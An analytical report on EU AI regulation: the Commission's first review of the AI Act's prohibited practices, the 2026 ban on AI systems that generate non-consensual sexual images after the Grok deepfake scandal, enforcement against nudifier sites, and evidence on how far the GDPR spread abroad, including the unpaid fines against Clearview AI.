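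Any ban must also be proportionate and respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects freedom to conduct a business and freedom of scientific research. On complex political and economic questions, the Court usually overrules legislators only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate.

### The first review and its two conditions

The first annual review was due in August 2025. *EU AI Act's first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall* (Bertuzzi, June 2025) reported that the Commission had postponed the review because the rules on general-purpose AI models were more urgent. The Commission adopted it on 20 May 2026, more than nine months late. The Act sets no penalty for the delay, but Parliament, the Council or a member state could have asked the EU courts to declare that the Commission had failed to act. Sweden did so successfully in 2015 over late rules on hormone-disrupting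 chemicals.

The Act contains criteria for adding uses to Annex III but none for adding bans to Article 5, so the European Commission derived its own from the purpose of the law. It set at least two conditions, and a practice must satisfy both:

- the practice is new or emerging, undermines EU values or Charter rights, and does not fall under an existing ban;
- other EU law leaves a gap that makes it necessary to review the bans.

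The Commission also expects substantial evidence that the practice is especially harmful and abusive.

The second condition makes Article 5 a last resort. The ban on scraping facial images, which largely repeats data protection law, might not have met it. The Commission keeps some discretion, because it recognises that other laws may approach a practice differently, with different means of enforcement, and so may not address all its risks. The conditions don't bind Parliament or the Council, which can adopt any ban the treaties allow.

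### The evidence

The Commission consulted member states about the list in Article 5. Their representatives discussed it on 13 May 2025 in a subgroup of the AI Board, the body through which countries coordinate their work on the Act. Most of those present saw no need to amend the list, and nine countries said the same in writing. They explained that they had no experience to judge by, since the bans were only three months old and authorities could not yet enforce them.

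A public consultation in June and July 2025 drew 547 responses, of which slightly more than 10% proposed new bans. Companies sent 150 of them and civil society organisations sent 56. The 10% figure is a poor measure of opinion on new bans, because the consultation was mainly about the rules for high-risk systems, and the Commission counted respondents who skipped the question about bans as satisfied with the list.

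The Commission's third source was the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It uses AI to collect reports of harm, mostly from the news, and contained 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to the end of May 2025. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. About 10% involved products with their own safety rules, including medical devices and self-driving vehicles. The Commission also set aside incidents that only required better labelling of AI content and those where the harm was hypothetical.

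That left roughly 1,100 incidents, about 30%, for closer study. Around two thirds of these involved a practice that Article 5 already banned or one similar enough for the Commission to consider a ban. The rest concerned high-risk uses. The Commission gave no exact figures for the later steps because the database's short summaries often lacked the details needed to classify an incident.

### What the Commission decided about each candidate

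The Commission dismissed some suggestions outright, including bans on AI-generated personas in political messaging and on cloned voices in consumer products. It examined six other candidates in more detail.

| Candidate | Who or what raised it | Rules the Commission considered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Consultation and incident data | Points (a) and (b) of Article 5, which do not apply | Potential gap |
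| Scams and financial fraud | Consultation and incident data | Points (a) and (b), if financial harm is significant | Monitor how countries interpret the harm condition |
| Emotion recognition in migration | Consultation | High-risk rules and a duty to inform people | No immediate need for a ban; consider further |
| Manipulative and addictive design | Consultation | Points (a) and (b), consumer law and the law on online platforms | Monitor |
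| Malware | One member state | Cybersecurity and criminal law | Monitor |
| Companion and mental support chatbots | One member state and consultation | Points (a) and (b), medical device law and transparency duties | Monitor |

The Commission found a potential gap for only one candidate, sexual deepfakes. Points (a) and (b) cover systems that lead people into harmful behaviour. An app that undresses a woman in a photograph harms her without influencing her behaviour, so neither ban applies. The Commission had already stated this view in a letter to Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, which Bertuzzi reported in March 2026.

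Parliament and the Council agreed to close this gap 13 days before the review appeared, although a footnote in the review still describes the Omnibus as under negotiation. The new law's recitals, collected in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, refer to the duty to keep Article 5 under review, but they justify the ban by the widespread use of the systems and cite no finding from the review. The first addition to the list therefore came from negotiations between legislators, and the annual review confirmed the need for it afterwards.

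The Commission also applied the second condition inconsistently. It thought malware needed no ban because EU law already covered cybersecurity and required countries to punish attacks on computer systems. But EU law also required them to punish the production and distribution of child sexual abuse material, and a 2024 directive required them to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes without consent. The Commission did not weigh these laws when it identified the gap. There are good reasons to ban the software as well as what people do with it, but they also apply to tools for making malware.

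For fraud, the Commission pointed out that points (a) and (b) may already apply, for example when a scammer uses a deepfake to impersonate a victim's relative. Authorities would have to show a plausible causal link between the AI system and the loss, and the loss would have to be significant. The Commission wants to see how member states interpret that threshold before it considers a separate ban.

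The Commission's reasoning on emotion recognition in migration is the weakest of the six. Respondents wanted a ban because they thought high-risk rules would not protect migrants enough. The Commission answered that there was no empirical evidence of this, but there could not have been any, because the high-risk rules for such systems had not begun to apply. The Omnibus has since postponed them until 2 December 2027, so evidence of how well they work is unlikely to exist before 2028.

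The Commission has since turned to other laws to address companion chatbots and addictive design. In September 2026 it proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would limit children's access to online services. According to Roeingh's *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (2026), companion chatbots open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The duty would also cover general-purpose chatbots. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors.

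In November the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act (Buza and Galdino de Magalhães Santos, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). The Commission's 2025 consultation on the law had covered manipulative and addictive design. If the two proposals pass, other EU law will cover more of the harm, so it will be harder for both practices to meet the second condition. The KIDS Act would still not cover adults who become dependent on a chatbot.

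### Weaknesses of the method

News reports are a biased sample of the harm AI does. A fake video of a celebrity gets into the papers, while a faulty system that assesses asylum seekers may not, because the people it affects often don't know that anyone used it. The database also covers the whole world, so many incidents took place under laws quite different from Europe's. The European Commission acknowledges that the data are incomplete and unverified, and it did not treat the number of incidents as decisive. But it used the lack of incidents as a reason against several suggestions, even though a lack of news coverage is poor evidence that a practice is harmless.

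The method also gives more weight to harm that has already happened. The first condition mentions "emerging" practices, but the Commission kept only incidents in which damage had occurred or had been reasonably likely. This works for high-risk classifications, which the Commission can add fairly quickly once problems appear, but less well for bans, which take longer to pass and sometimes target irreversible harm. A ban on AI that might be conscious would be hard to justify under this method, because no one can yet document the harm it is meant to prevent.

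Governments were reluctant to act before they had experience of enforcement. That was reasonable for judging the existing bans, because enforcement shows whether a ban's limits are clear and whether companies can evade it. Enforcement shows much less about practices that the Act does not ban, because authorities have no reason to investigate them under Article 5. The Commission has asked market surveillance authorities to watch for harmful uses that the bans miss, which may help if they have the staff.

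Because publication was also delayed, the first review is best read as a description of the situation in mid-2025. The incident data stopped almost a year before publication, and the consultations were nearly as old. The Commission concluded that a fuller assessment would be possible only once the bans had applied for at least a year, but they had already applied for more than 15 months when the review was published.

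### The second review

The Commission wrote in May 2026 that its next assessment was due that year, but it had not published one by early December. The Commission will have better evidence this time because authorities can now enforce the bans. Member states compared their work on prohibited practices at an AI Board meeting on 18 November, but the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) does not mention a second review.

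Companion chatbots may get more attention this time. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, met two days before the Board and discussed AI companions as a possible subject for the Forum's advice. Article 112 requires the Commission to take the findings of relevant bodies into account, but the Commission can disagree with them.

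## The 2026 ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent

The Commission's first review found one potential gap in Article 5, sexual deepfakes, which had by then been a public scandal for more than four months. The scandal concerned Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on his social network X. In late December 2025, X users began posting requests such as "put her in a bikini" under photographs of women, and Grok replied in public with the altered pictures. Some users asked for sexual poses, others for blood and bruises. Over 24 hours in early January, Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour, 84 times as many as the five largest deepfake websites together. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images from the campaign group Center for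 Countering Digital Hate.

European regulators already had laws they could use. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) reports that investigations into X began almost immediately under EU data protection law and the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle argues that this duty should have helped prevent the scandal, and asks whether Europe needs new AI rules or better enforcement of existing laws.

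That objection to a new ban is strong for X but weaker for the many small "nudifier" websites, which exist to undress people in uploaded photos. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, point out that the strongest duties in the Digital Services Act apply only to the largest platforms, while most sexual deepfakes are on small and often offshore sites. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. About one in six of the female members appeared in deepfake pornography or in connection with it.

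### How a simplification bill came to include a ban

The Digital Omnibus contained no new ban when the Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. *Momentum builds for EU AI Act to ban sexualized deep fakes* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by early February 2026, Spain, France, Ireland and Slovenia wanted to add one because of Grok. It also reported that legal constraints might prevent them from doing so. Amendments have to relate to the proposal they change, and a ban does not obviously belong in a bill meant to reduce the burden on companies.

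The final text suggests how legislators dealt with this problem. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law exists to address "implementation challenges" in the AI Act. The recital that justifies the ban ends with almost the same words, on the grounds that companies needed clarity about their obligations. This links the ban to the bill's stated purpose, though only weakly.

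The Council included a ban in its negotiating mandate in March 2026, and Parliament wrote one into its text. Since both institutions wanted a ban, negotiators only had to agree on the wording, which they did on 7 May. Parliament approved the package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The abstentions are a poor measure of support for the ban, because the same vote postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The Council then approved the package in June and the law entered into force in July, but companies had until 2 December to comply with the ban.

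Parliament and the Council moved quickly on the bill because, without it, the rules for many high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August 2026, before the technical standards were ready. That deadline was unrelated to deepfakes, but it sped up the ban because the ban was in the same bill. A separate bill would have needed a new Commission proposal and would have had no such deadline.

The Commission published its review only after the deal of 7 May. If legislators had waited for the review to identify the gap, the Commission could not have started drafting a proposal until the point when the actual ban was nearly law. So far, the annual review looks like a poor way to start a new ban, though it can supply arguments for one. Supporters of another ban would probably do better to try to add it to a bill already under negotiation, but legislators may not include a harmful practice that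 has caused no scandal.

### What counts as a prohibited image

The European Union added two bans, points (ba) and (bb) of Article 5(1). Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's consent. Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", terms that come from data protection law. The person must agree to the particular generation or alteration, so posting nude photographs online does not count as consent to an AI-generated sex video.

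The recitals define intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. They exclude realistic pictures of partly naked people if no intimate parts are visible and no sexually explicit activity takes place. Requests to put a woman in a bikini made Grok notorious and prompted the ban, but the ban therefore usually does not cover them. It could cover pictures of a transparent bikini. Data protection law may still apply to the ordinary bikini pictures, but Article 5 would not prevent everything that happened in the Grok affair.

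A depiction counts as realistic if the person's face, voice or body looks or sounds credible, even if the setting is absurd. Cartoons and physically impossible bodies do not count. Paragraph 1b also excludes edits to existing intimate pictures that neither expose more of the body nor change the nature of the sexual activity, such as adjusting the brightness or replacing the background. Doctors may use AI to produce anatomical images of patients who consent and, in emergencies, of patients who cannot consent.

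Point (bb) covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, as a 2011 EU directive defines it. Consent is irrelevant, and the ban also covers wholly synthetic material. An exception applies where national law recognises a "without right" defence. This protects police who handle such material in an investigation, and testers who try to make a system produce it to check its safeguards.

### From a ban to a duty to build safeguards

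Paragraph 1a determines when a provider breaks either ban. One way is to sell a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, called the law an "outright ban on AI nudification apps", which fairly describes this purpose test.

A general-purpose image generator has no such purpose, so legislators added a safeguards test. A provider fails it only if both of these statements are true:

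- the system's design, training or functions make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical changes;
- the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

Many capable image generators would meet the first condition if they had no filters, so most cases will depend on the safeguards. A company can keep selling a model that can undress people in images as long as it stops customers from using it that way. The recitals list ways to do this, including removing sexual images from the training data, training the model to refuse, checking prompts and outputs, and detecting abusive accounts. In effect, the safeguards test is an ordinary product requirement, but it is in Article 5 and carries the fines for prohibited practices.

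The two tests affect companies very differently. A nudifier site sells little except the banned function, so it has no lawful version to offer. For xAI, the function is a small part of a large product, so the company can switch it off and keep its European customers. The standard theory of the Brussels effect therefore predicts that nudifiers will leave the European market and that general-purpose providers will add safeguards, though perhaps only in Europe.

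The recitals require AI systems intended to make nude images of consenting people, such as those on adult sites, to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person in the picture. A box that the user ticks hardly meets this standard, because it records the user's agreement rather than that person's consent.

Deployers break the ban only if they use a system with the intention of making prohibited material. An advertising agency that uses a poorly protected image generator for lawful work does not break it, even if the system produces a nude picture by accident. Someone who bypasses a lawful system's filters to make a fake nude image of a colleague could break the ban, but may not count as a deployer, because the Act's duties for deployers do not cover purely personal use unless it is criminal. EU criminal law requires countries to punish people who share sexual deepfakes,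 so someone who makes one without sharing it may escape both the Act and criminal punishment if national law does not forbid making them.

### How good the safeguards must be

Article 5 does not define "reasonable and adequate". Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material. That is a lower standard than the Article's requirement to "reliably prevent" it. If users of a large service made a million attempts a day and its filters stopped 99.9% of them, the service would still produce 1,000 illegal images daily. A regulator could reasonably consider those filters state of the art even though a victim could reasonably consider them unreliable.

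Before the law passed, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a Berlin campaign group, was concerned about this vagueness. It supported limiting the ban to systems without adequate safeguards, but wanted legislators to define clearly which image, video and audio editors the ban covered. It also warned of side effects for open-source AI. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download cannot later add filters to the downloaded copies, and users can remove the filters that came with it. The recitals partly allow for this, because a provider only has to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system.

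It is unclear when removing a filter becomes a "significant technical modification", after which the original developer is no longer responsible under the safeguards test. If retraining a model on a few hundred pornographic images counts as significant, whoever retrained it is mainly responsible. If it does not, publishing a powerful image model openly becomes risky in Europe. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open models explicitly.

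The Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans on 2 December, the day they began to apply, and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore had to comply before even a non-binding interpretation was final. The bans' vague wording allows the required safeguards to improve with the technology without a new law. But until authorities or courts decide some cases, cautious companies will filter too much, while careless ones will argue that their filters were adequate.

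### The first days of enforcement

Nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December, according to Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. Most seemed to rely on checkboxes and pop-up warnings about consent. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a woman or man who did not exist, to avoid harming anyone. None rejected the picture because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free. Undressing an invented adult is legal, so the test does not prove that the sites would have broken the law with a real photograph. But effective safeguards would need to distinguish real people from invented ones, and nothing in the results suggests that these sites could do so.

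These sites disobeyed the ban instead of leaving Europe or changing their products, an option that the theory of the Brussels effect mostly ignores. The theory assumes that a regulator can punish companies or exclude them from the market, but a small site with anonymous owners outside the EU has little reason to fear either. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that the only one of the ten sites that seemed to have gone offline operated under Estonian law. It was also the site that a European authority could most easily reach, though one site is too few to establish a pattern.

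On the ban's first afternoon, Lena Schilling, a Green member of the European Parliament, compared it to "a speed limit without speed cameras". It was early to make that judgment, although the authorities had known the start date since the summer. Some countries were unprepared. The Austrian Green party complained that Austria had still not named an authority to enforce the ban (Grüne, 2026).

National authorities are responsible for most independent nudifier sites. The Omnibus makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for AI systems that are part of very large platforms such as X, and for most systems whose provider belongs to the same group as the developer of the underlying model. Grok on X meets both descriptions. The AI Office, the EU's best-resourced AI regulator, will therefore deal with the company that can most easily comply, while national offices, some of which barely exist,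 will handle the sites that the ban fits best.

The fines are also less of a deterrent to small sites than the headline figure of €35 million suggests. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that small companies face the lower of the Act's two limits, so a site with annual sales of €2 million would owe at most 7% of that, or €140,000.

The Commission has so far put more pressure on the companies through which people find nudifiers. Its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* announced formal requests for information to Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta about how they keep such apps off their services. The Commission sent these requests under the Digital Services Act because Article 5 puts no duty on an app store or search engine that only leads users to a prohibited system. Article 5 probably puts no duty on "gateway" sites either,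 which post a person's biography or portrait beside a link to a nudifier. Shultz and colleagues found such pages for 22 members of the European Parliament.

### What xAI restricted, and where

xAI changed Grok in January 2026, almost a year before the ban applied. On 9 January it limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers, but other people could still use the edit button on X or the separate Grok app and website. Five days later X's safety team announced further restrictions in a statement that the German broadcaster DW quotes at length. The Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and this applied to "all users". X would also block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

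News organisations disagreed about what this meant. The Associated Press article *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that the limit on editing applied only in some places. The newsletter article *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes the editing limit as worldwide and only the limit on generating new images as regional. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, found it unclear which functions X had removed and which it had only blocked by location.

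The newsletter's interpretation fits the statement best, since X mentioned jurisdictions only when describing the generation of new images. But the promise about editing covered only the Grok account on X, not the separate app or website, and X did not fully keep it. A day after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter pictures with X's edit button. In June 2026, people were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes.

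xAI announced a worldwide restriction, which it only partly carried out, and a regional one. The regional restriction shows that xAI can easily vary this function by country. If the AI Office now demands better safeguards, xAI could provide them only in Europe.

### Influence or parallel reaction

The EU's new ban cannot have caused the January restrictions, because it did not exist yet. European pressure under older laws may have contributed. French ministers reported Grok to prosecutors on 2 January and asked regulators to check X's compliance with the Digital Services Act. But governments on several continents were pressuring X in the same two weeks, and some had gone further than any in Europe.

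| Date | Who acted | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | United States | Made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes without consent, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request |
| 10–16 January 2026 | Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Blocked Grok, for periods of five days to three weeks |
| 12 January 2026 | United Kingdom | Opened an investigation into X, and announced that it would activate a criminal offence of creating such images and ban nudification apps |
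| 14 January 2026 | California | Opened an investigation into xAI |
| February 2026 | 61 data protection authorities | Issued a joint warning to developers and users of image generators |
| April 2026 | Canada | Amended a criminal law bill to cover AI-generated and "nearly nude" images |
| 7 May 2026 | European Union | Agreed to ban the AI systems themselves |

The American and British measures came too early to have resulted from the EU's ban. The American law predates the Grok scandal, and Britain announced its ban on nudification apps about two months before the Council adopted its mandate. The Canadian amendment came after that mandate, but it covers nearly nude images, which the EU leaves out, so it seems to be a parallel reaction to the same harm rather than a copy.

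The clearest cases of a single government changing xAI's conduct come from Asia. The Philippines lifted its block after xAI agreed to remove certain tools, and Malaysia did so after X announced additional safety measures. Both countries have smaller markets than Europe's, and both used existing powers to cut off the service within days, without needing a new AI law. This market pressure worked faster than the kind Bradford describes, but the company could give up the disputed function and keep the rest of its business.

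Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes* describes the joint warning of the 61 authorities, which is the nearest thing to an international agreement in this case. The authorities created no new duties and reminded companies of laws that already applied to them.

American and British regulators have concentrated on removing images after someone has posted them, while the EU ban applies "a step earlier in the supply chain", as ComplexDiscovery puts it. Other countries may copy the EU's approach, and such borrowing would be easy to recognise because the EU's text is public and detailed. The EU is behind on removal, however, because none of its laws sets a fixed deadline like the 48 hours that Shultz and colleagues report for the United States and Britain.

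If enforcement improves, the nudifier sites may follow the example of MrDeepFakes, once among the largest sites for deepfake pornography. In April 2024 it began to block British visitors because Britain was planning to outlaw the making of such images. It stayed open elsewhere for another year, then closed entirely in May 2025, apparently because of a supplier's decision. The site blamed the loss of a "critical service provider".

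Today's nudifiers also depend on large companies. Mantzarlis found that they use services from Cloudflare and Google, and that at least two send photos to a model labelled Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba publishes for anyone to download. Cloudflare and Google could stop serving a nudifier worldwide, and European regulators have far more influence over them than over an anonymous site owner. But Alibaba could not recall copies of Qwen that are already in use.

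## Data protection law and Clearview AI

The ban on nudifiers is too new to show how far an EU rule can spread, but data protection law has a longer record. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. It requires organisations to have a legal ground, such as consent, before they collect or use information about people, and it gives people rights to see, correct and delete that information. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

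The GDPR has clearly influenced other countries' legislation, although less than the number of privacy laws worldwide suggests. It has less influence on companies outside Europe, and European regulators have failed almost completely against Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches to the police.

### Privacy laws before and after the GDPR

By March 2025, 172 countries had a data privacy law (Greenleaf, *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws*, 2025). Sweden passed the first national one in 1973, 22 years before the EU had a general data privacy law.

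Most of these countries had a privacy law before the GDPR could have influenced them much. Greenleaf gives an average of 5.4 new laws a year since 2020, which implies that about 145 of the 172 countries already had one at the start of that year. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) counts differently, but its *Identifying global privacy laws relevant DPAs* shows a similar pattern, with 120 countries in 2017 and 137 seven years later.

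These numbers understate the EU's influence. The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive that many countries had already used as a model, so a law from 2005 may draw heavily on EU law. The totals also miss countries that rewrote an existing law. Greenleaf (2025), in *Global data privacy laws 2025*, found that only 12 more countries had gained data privacy laws in 2023 and 2024, and concluded for the first time that revisions had become more important than new laws.

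Why a country copies the GDPR also matters. CEPA, an American think tank that maps laws resembling the GDPR, gives the example of Albania, whose parliament replaced a 2008 law in December 2024 with one that explicitly follows the GDPR. But Albania wants to join the EU, and candidates have to adopt EU law anyway. Brazil is better evidence of the GDPR's influence, because it has no prospect of membership and had no general data protection law until 2018, when it passed one with many of the GDPR's features.

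CEPA thinks governments copied EU data protection law partly because they shared Europe's concerns and partly to keep data flowing. Shared concerns would have produced some privacy laws even without the EU, but the EU controls the flow of data and can offer it as a reward.

### Adequacy decisions

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to other countries, since a company could otherwise escape the law by moving its data abroad. The Commission can lift this restriction for a country through an adequacy decision, a finding that the country protects personal data well enough. Companies can then send data there as freely as to another member state. Without a decision, they usually have to sign special contracts and check whether the country's laws, including those on surveillance, would undermine those contracts.

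The Court of Justice held in 2015 that a country outside the EU provides adequate data protection only if its protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. A government that wants an adequacy decision therefore has a good reason to copy EU law, and companies that handle European data have a reason to lobby for that.

At the end of 2025, only 15 countries and territories had an adequacy decision, including Argentina, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Most countries with privacy laws have therefore never received one, although some may still hope to.

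Paul Schwartz (2019), an American legal scholar, found that the EU negotiated with other countries and accepted different routes to adequacy instead of simply imposing its rules. Japan agreed to extra safeguards that protect only data arriving from the EU, so a Japanese company may treat a French customer's data more carefully than a Japanese customer's. The United States still has no general federal privacy law. The EU's 2023 adequacy decision for the United States covers only companies that sign up to a set of privacy principles, and the Court of Justice had struck down two earlier arrangements of this kind. Countries with more bargaining power seem to have had to copy fewer of the EU's rules.

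The AI Act has no equivalent of an adequacy decision. A country that copies Article 5 doesn't get easier access to the European market, so the Act lacks the strongest incentive behind the spread of data protection law.

### Websites and the companies that track their visitors

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that the GDPR changed companies' behaviour where it did not apply. The study followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and counted the outside domains each homepage contacted as it loaded. A news site, for example, may contact Google to measure its audience and an advertising company to fill a banner. Each contact can pass on data about the visitor, and contacts that set a cookie let the outside company recognise the visitor's device later.

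Peukert and colleagues grouped the sites by whether they had a European audience and where their owners were based. They then estimated how much the number of outside domains rose or fell when the GDPR took effect, after accounting for existing trends.

| Owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains | Change in domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
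| EU | Elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Elsewhere | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row shows a small Brussels effect, because these sites had no legal duty to change. The average site in this group contacted about 15 outside domains, so a 2.2% fall means roughly one fewer domain for every three sites.

The effect was also brief. By November 2018 these sites were contacting far more outside domains than just before the GDPR. Their use of cookies returned to its old level by October, then fell again in all four groups at about the time Apple and Mozilla began blocking tracking cookies in their browsers. Many owners did not know in 2018 whether the law covered them, so some of the initial fall may have been caution rather than a decision to follow European rules worldwide. The study also has no control group, because the GDPR could have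 affected any website.

A more recent study, *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), tested 525 popular websites from several countries and found that they made 50.5% fewer connections to trackers for visitors in Germany and Spain than for visitors outside the EU. Only 28% of the sites showed cookie banners in every country. The others showed them mainly in the EU or nowhere, which makes cookie banners a weaker example of the Brussels effect than their familiarity suggests. The study calls this pattern a "Brussels shield" because the law protects people in Europe but does little for anyone else.

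*RegTrack* (2026) found a similar gap even on sites without a visible cookie banner. These sites contacted 8–10 advertising and tracking domains on visits from the EU and 37–58 on visits from elsewhere.

Some European companies also treat European and American visitors differently. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) compared the cookie banners that 1,003 EU websites showed to each group. On 139 of the sites, Americans saw a different banner or none, although the GDPR covers companies based in the EU wherever their visitors are.

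### Privacy rights for Americans

Supporters of Bradford's theory often cite Google and Facebook's announcements in 2018 that they would extend their new privacy policies to users everywhere. In *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), Jens Frankenreiter tested whether other companies did the same. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites from November 2017 to October 2019, then had a sample checked by hand against nine of the GDPR's requirements, such as the right to have data deleted.

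Of 150 American websites in that sample, 52 met most of the requirements for European users by October 2018, but only 10 did for Americans. On average, the sites met about three of the nine requirements for Europeans and 1.2 for Americans. Amazon rewrote its European policies and left the American one unchanged. Pinterest gave everyone the same document, but its list of rights began "If you're an EEA user, you can" (the EEA, or European Economic Area, is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

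Pinterest's policy helps explain why another study reached a more favourable result. *Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) found that 75% of companies used the same privacy policy for their American and European sites. The sample was 177 companies, according to *Catching Spills*, NYU Law's interview with the two researchers. But the same policy can still reserve the new rights for Europeans, so the 75% figure doesn't mean that three quarters of the companies gave Americans the GDPR's protections. The sample and the terms examined also differed from Frankenreiter's.

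The two studies differ on why some companies extended their protections. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found that cheaper protections spread more often, as the usual theory predicts. Frankenreiter doubts that the cost of keeping two versions was the main reason. If it were, companies with many European users should have been more likely to adopt one standard, and so should small companies, which can least afford a second system. But among 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies, the share of European visitors made no clear difference, and larger sites were more likely to treat all users alike.

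Dating and adult sites were also unusually likely to extend the protections, probably because their customers care a lot about privacy. Frankenreiter suggests that Google and Facebook may have wanted to reassure users or persuade American politicians that no new law was necessary. A company with such motives can later withdraw the protections. In April 2018, Airbnb's policy offered deletion to all users, but by January 2019 it offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

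### Why some rules spread further than others

The results differ partly because the studies measured different kinds of rule. A company can limit a right to Europeans by adding one sentence to its policy, and it saves money each time it refuses a request from anyone else. Code from an outside tracker is part of the page, so in 2018 a small site may have found it easier to remove the code for everyone than to build a second version of the page. This may be why Peukert and colleagues found most of the change among less popular sites.

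The distinction between rights and site design can fade as technology improves. Companies now sell consent software that detects a visitor's location and loads trackers to match, so even a small site can run two versions cheaply. The 2026 measurements suggest that many sites now do this. A rule that spreads abroad because companies find it hard to separate their markets may therefore lose its effect there even if the law stays the same.

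Rules about a company's internal organisation may last longer. The GDPR requires some companies to appoint a data protection officer, and a company has little reason to make that person ignore its American business. NYU Law reports that a physical presence in the EU was the strongest predictor of whether a company extended GDPR protections to Americans. Marotta-Wurgler suggests that European staff persuade their American colleagues to take the law seriously. An office also gives regulators an address, employees and assets, which they have lacked with Clearview.

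### The fines against Clearview AI

Clearview AI, based in New York, copies photographs of people from public websites and social networks. Its software turns each face into a numerical code. When a police officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, the software looks for similar codes and returns the matching photographs with links to the pages they came from. The database holds about 60 billion images, hence the title of Julie Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces"). Clearview did not ask the people pictured, many of them Europeans, for consent.

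European privacy groups jointly challenged Clearview AI in May 2021 (Euronews, *European privacy groups challenge facial scan firm Clearview*, 2021). Regulators in several countries then ruled against the company.

| Authority | Date | Penalty | Main order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | January 2021 | None | Delete the numerical code of one man who had complained |
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting data on people in Italy and delete what it holds |
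| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | The same for UK residents |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | The same for people in Greece |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to show that it had obeyed | The same for people in France |
| Austria | May 2023 | None | Delete one complainant's data |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, and up to €5.1 million more if it continued | Stop the violations |

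The penalties from EU countries total about €96 million, excluding the additional Dutch penalty. Clearview is not known to have paid any of it. After the Dutch decision, the company said it had no place of business or customers in the EU and called the fine unenforceable.

In practice, that was probably right. Frankenreiter notes that a government may be unable to enforce its laws against a company with no presence or assets on its territory unless another country helps. Courts in most countries can refuse to enforce a foreign judgment that conflicts with their country's fundamental values, and American courts traditionally do not collect foreign governments' fines. To prevent this problem, the GDPR requires many foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU, but a company that ignores the rest of the law can ignore that duty too.

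Regulators have had more success with Clearview's potential customers. In February 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used Clearview without authorisation. This kind of enforcement can keep European police from using the product, but it can't stop an officer in Texas from using it to search for a German tourist.

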